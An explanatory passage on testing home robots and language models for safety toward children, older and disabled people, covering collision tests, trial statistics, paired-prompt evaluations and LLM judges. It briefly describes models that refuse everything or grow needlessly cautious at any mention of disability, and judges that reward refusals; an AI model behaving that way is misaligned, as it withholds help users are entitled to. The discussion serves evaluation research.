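To test the switch from one profile to another, a tester could pull a child dummy on a rail out from behind a sofa while the robot is working at adult speed, and time how long the robot takes to slow to the child limit. If it takes 0.4 seconds in total, the robot has to detect a child running at 3 m/s from at least 1.2 m away. If the software needs another half second of video to identify the person as a child, the distance grows to 2.7 m, and few living rooms have that much clear floor around every piece of furniture.

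The robot should also become less cautious when the reason for caution has gone. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend trials with noisy sensors and hidden people that check, among other things, "whether unnecessary caution subsides as uncertainty resolves". They also recommend timing how long a robot takes to get back within its limits after breaking one, and separately reporting the trials in which it never does, because an average recovery time would leave those out.

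### Dummies, body models and volunteers

Whether a limit suits a group is a question about bodies, and every available method answers only part of it.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Spring-and-pad instrument | Peak force and pressure at one point | Injury, falls, sliding contact |
| Child crash dummy | Head acceleration, chest compression, how a passive body falls | Pain, bruises, whether a real child would keep his balance |
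| Computer body model | Loads on bones and organs for many sizes and postures | Anything beyond the injury data used to check the model |
| Pig skin | Visible damage from rubbing or edges | Pain, or healing in old or diabetic skin |
| Healthy adult volunteers | Where pain begins | Limits for people unlike them |

Crash dummies are expensive, and Bessler and colleagues note that they were not designed for long contacts such as a cuff around a leg. Tests with a simpler dummy limb can miss the fault they are meant to find. If its knee is a plain hinge like the exoskeleton's, the two line up perfectly, and the harmful forces from misalignment never appear.

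A computer model can be any size, so in principle it suits children better than a dummy does. But somebody has to check its predictions against real injuries, and agreement between a model and a dummy is weaker evidence than it seems if both rely on the same scaled adult data.

### Why children do not take part in pain tests

The researchers in the Korean trial took many precautions even though their volunteers were healthy adults. The hospital's ethics board approved the trial only after changes to eligibility, recruitment advertising and insurance. The researchers started at 0.8 m/s and increased the speed in steps of 0.1 m/s, with a limit of 2 m/s based on tests on the skin of miniature pigs. They avoided the hand and the pelvis because a blow might break a bone, and gave standing volunteers a support to hold. They stopped when a volunteer reported pain or a sensation that lasted more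 than 15 minutes.

The most important of these safeguards rely on a volunteer who understands the risk and can say when to stop. A toddler cannot do either, and a person with advanced dementia may not be able to. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, allows research that offers no benefit to participants who cannot consent only if it aims to improve the health of the group they belong to, cannot be done with people who can consent, and carries minimal risk and burden. A pain study on toddlers might meet the first two conditions, but its burden would be hard to call minimal, because researchers would have to hit a child with increasing force until it hurt.

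Leaving children, older people and disabled people out of direct measurements is a risk, because they will encounter robots anyway. Accident records, dummies, body models and scaled adult data can substitute for those measurements. Each has its own errors, so a limit based on them should be set at the cautious end of the range until better evidence justifies raising it.

But ethics explains only some of the gaps. Most of the people with diabetes, high blood pressure or asthma whom the Korean trial excluded can give consent. Gentler studies could include them, using an endpoint other than pain, such as the first reddening of the skin, for people who have lost feeling.

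Tests of recognition need no physical contact. Children can run about behind a clear screen, in view of the robot's cameras, while its motors are off. If the children are willing and their parents give permission, they can take part at hardly more risk than playing in a playground.

### How many trials are enough

If a robot gets through $n$ trials without a failure, its true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the results leave plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

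$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule is an approximation for large $n$, so the first two rows of the table use the exact formula.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
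| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Three test runs without a failure therefore rule out very little. They are a reasonable check on an arm that repeats one movement almost exactly, but they are nearly useless for testing software that has to recognise people.

In the family home described earlier, the detector had to recognise about 98.6% of children before normal speed was worth the risk. To support a miss rate of at most 1.4%, it would have to recognise about 215 different children without missing any. If it missed one, the upper bound on the miss rate would rise from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of children tested, so the tester would need about 340 children with no other misses.

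Physical testing quickly becomes too slow as failures get rarer. At two minutes each, 30,000 trials would take one robot six weeks of running day and night. A simulation can run that many in an afternoon, but the bound on the failure rate then applies to simulated children, who behave only in ways a programmer thought to include.

### Averages and repeated trials

A high overall success rate can hide frequent failures in a small group. Suppose a robot fails in 5 of 950 test encounters with people on foot and in 10 of 50 with wheelchair users. Its overall success rate is 98.5%, but it fails in one in five encounters with wheelchair users. Adding more people on foot to the test would raise the overall rate without helping wheelchair users.

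Each group should have its own pass criterion and enough trials to support it. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each of six groups takes 1,800 trials without a failure. Manufacturers will reasonably object to the cost, since the list of groups could always grow. It makes sense to choose groups by the characteristic that creates the risk, such as a low head height, a thin cane or poor balance, because one group can then cover several diagnoses.

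Repeating trials with the same few people does not make up for having a small sample. If 20 people each walked past the robot 50 times with no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3%, but only if all 1,000 trials were independent. They are not, because each person's height, gait and any walking frame stay the same from trial to trial. If the detector always missed a particular 5% of people, there would be a 36% chance that none of them was among the 20 and the test recorded no failures.

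A standard correction estimates how many independent trials the data are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per person, and $r$ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With $r = 0.1$, the 1,000 trials give as much information as about 170 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1.8%. With $r = 1$, they give only as much as 20. A test without failures gives no way to estimate $r$, so it is more cautious to use the number of people as the sample size.

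### Changing only the user

To test a language model, evaluators can ask it the same question twice, changing one fact about the user. If the question is whether to take two more paracetamol tablets, the answer should change if the user is four years old or has dementia, but not if the user is deaf or uses a wheelchair. A good test includes both kinds of change, because a model that becomes more cautious at any mention of disability would do very well if tested only on changes that should affect the answer.

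Each answer then needs two scores, one for harm and one for over-restriction. A model that refuses everything scores 0% for harm and 100% for over-restriction, so the two scores should not be averaged together. The harmless questions also have to come from vulnerable users, which they did not in U-SafeBench.

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers should run each prompt several times. Ten runs of one question still reveal little about how the model answers other questions, just as 50 walks by one person reveal little about how other people walk. Testers learn more by rewording the question, because one model in the robot experiments treated an "elderly" person differently from an "older adult".

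### Do evaluators need to know the user?

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money that anyone might ask. Professionals in each field wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

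Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, the scores stayed at 5 or rose towards 6. For those with medium vulnerability, the health scores fell by about a point and the financial scores stayed about the same.

A judge told that a user is poor, ill and isolated might mark down any answer. In the second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question so that the models could adapt their answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, which suggests that the judge was at least partly responding to the answers' content. A gap of about a point remained, so a few facts in the question can't replace an evaluator who knows the user's whole situation.

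Nobody compared o3's scores with those of doctors or financial advisers, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The scale also measures only safety, so an answer full of warnings could score well but be useless.

### Can a model judge by a different standard?

Testing with different standards for different users requires an LLM judge that applies those standards. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models new safety policies and checked whether their verdicts changed to match. One policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another classed every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for help. In one multilingual test, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although under the new policies over 15% should have changed.

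The judges seem to have understood the policies. When the researchers removed the word "safety" and asked them to sort the same material into categories 1 and 2 by the same rules, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. When the word is present, they probably fall back on the idea of safety they learned in training.

This conflicts with Kempermann and colleagues' results less than it seems to, because their profiles gave the judge new information about a person, while Alloula and colleagues' policies contradicted what the judges had already learned. The problem is likely to show up in tests for over-restriction. If the test requires a plain answer about doses for a healthy adult, a judge trained to be cautious about the subject may still reward a refusal. Testers can guard against this by first having people label a few hundred paired answers, then using only a judge whose verdicts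 change where the human verdicts do.

Simulated users have a similar weakness. A language model can play a woman with dementia through thousands of conversations, which helps find bad failures with little effort. But it will probably make her more coherent than she is, and it won't walk away halfway through a sentence, as she might. Even the study by Kempermann and colleagues, which based its questions on real Reddit posts, had a model write them and asked people what they would disclose instead of observing what they did. Conversations donated by real users are a better check, though the people who donate them may be the least vulnerable.

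### Trials with the people the robot is for

Robots should be tested with people late and in stages. Bessler and colleagues want mechanical tests with dummies finished before any patient uses a rehabilitation robot. After such tests, a home robot could be tried with healthy adults while someone keeps a hand on the stop button, then with the intended users in a laboratory, then in a few supervised homes, before a limited release. Testers should decide in advance how many failures at each stage would send the robot back to the previous one.

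Home trials can record many encounters in only a few homes. For example, 20 homes with 50 encounters a day for 30 days give 30,000 encounters. These are weaker evidence for a failure rate of one in 10,000 than 30,000 independent encounters would be, because encounters in the same home are likely to be similar.

The trials also have to run over repeated sessions. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a person who trusts a robot too much may have safely taken a cup from it a hundred times, and a single session can't reproduce that experience. They recommend recording what people do, such as how often they step in or pull back, because what people say about their trust often doesn't match how they act.

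Disabled and older people should help to write the tests as well as take them. Engineers can measure whether a robot spills a drink, but they are badly placed to judge whether a man who waits four minutes for it has been helped. The organisations behind CEN's agreement were research institutes, universities, companies, an insurer and a workplace regulator. The list includes no organisation of disabled or older people and, according to the foreword, may not cover everyone with a stake.

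Asking users directly instead of professionals may also lose little expertise. Kempermann and colleagues had professionals rank the facts that matter most for safe health advice, and had ordinary users rank the facts they would mention. The two groups' top-five lists shared 4.5 items on average.

### After release

If 1,000 robots each meet 100 people a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 encounters would happen about ten times a day. Six weeks of continuous testing could barely rule out a failure that rare, so some failures will be found only after release, and only if someone keeps a count of them.

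Complaints alone will undercount collisions and near misses, because a resident with dementia may not remember that a robot bumped her. The robot should keep a short record of each one, including which safety profile was active and why. It should also count ordinary encounters, so that the incident rate can be calculated. The record should note which group each person belongs to, if they have agreed to share this, or the average will still hide failures that mainly affect one group.

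EU law already requires monitoring of medical devices, and according to Bessler and colleagues, the manufacturer must plan it before the device can go on sale. A user survey may be enough for the lowest risk class, while the highest can require data on safety and performance in use. Most home robots are not medical devices, so these rules don't apply to them.

Under COVR's protocol, any change to the robot's program requires a new validation, and each safety configuration needs its own test. A robot with four profiles, three tools and five points of contact needs 180 test collisions if each combination is run three times. That is feasible once a year but hardly every two weeks, which is how often some robots' software is updated. If the safety filter is separate from the task planner, the manufacturer can update the planner without changing the filter and repeat only the most dangerous collisions.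 Personal settings need tests at both ends of the permitted range.

A language model can't be divided up so neatly, because training meant to improve its jokes may also change what it says about tablets. The practical answer is to run the full set of paired questions on every new version and keep some pairs secret so that developers can't train on them. The judge should also stay the same, because if the model and the judge change together, nobody can tell which one changed the score.

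Article 9(9) of the EU's AI Act comes close to requiring separate tests for different groups. Providers of high-risk AI systems must consider whether a system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Like the footnote in the draft of ISO 13482, the article requires manufacturers to consider the question but sets no pass criterion. Makers of home robots may not have even that duty for some time, because the Commission has until August 2028 to write the equivalent safeguards for machinery.
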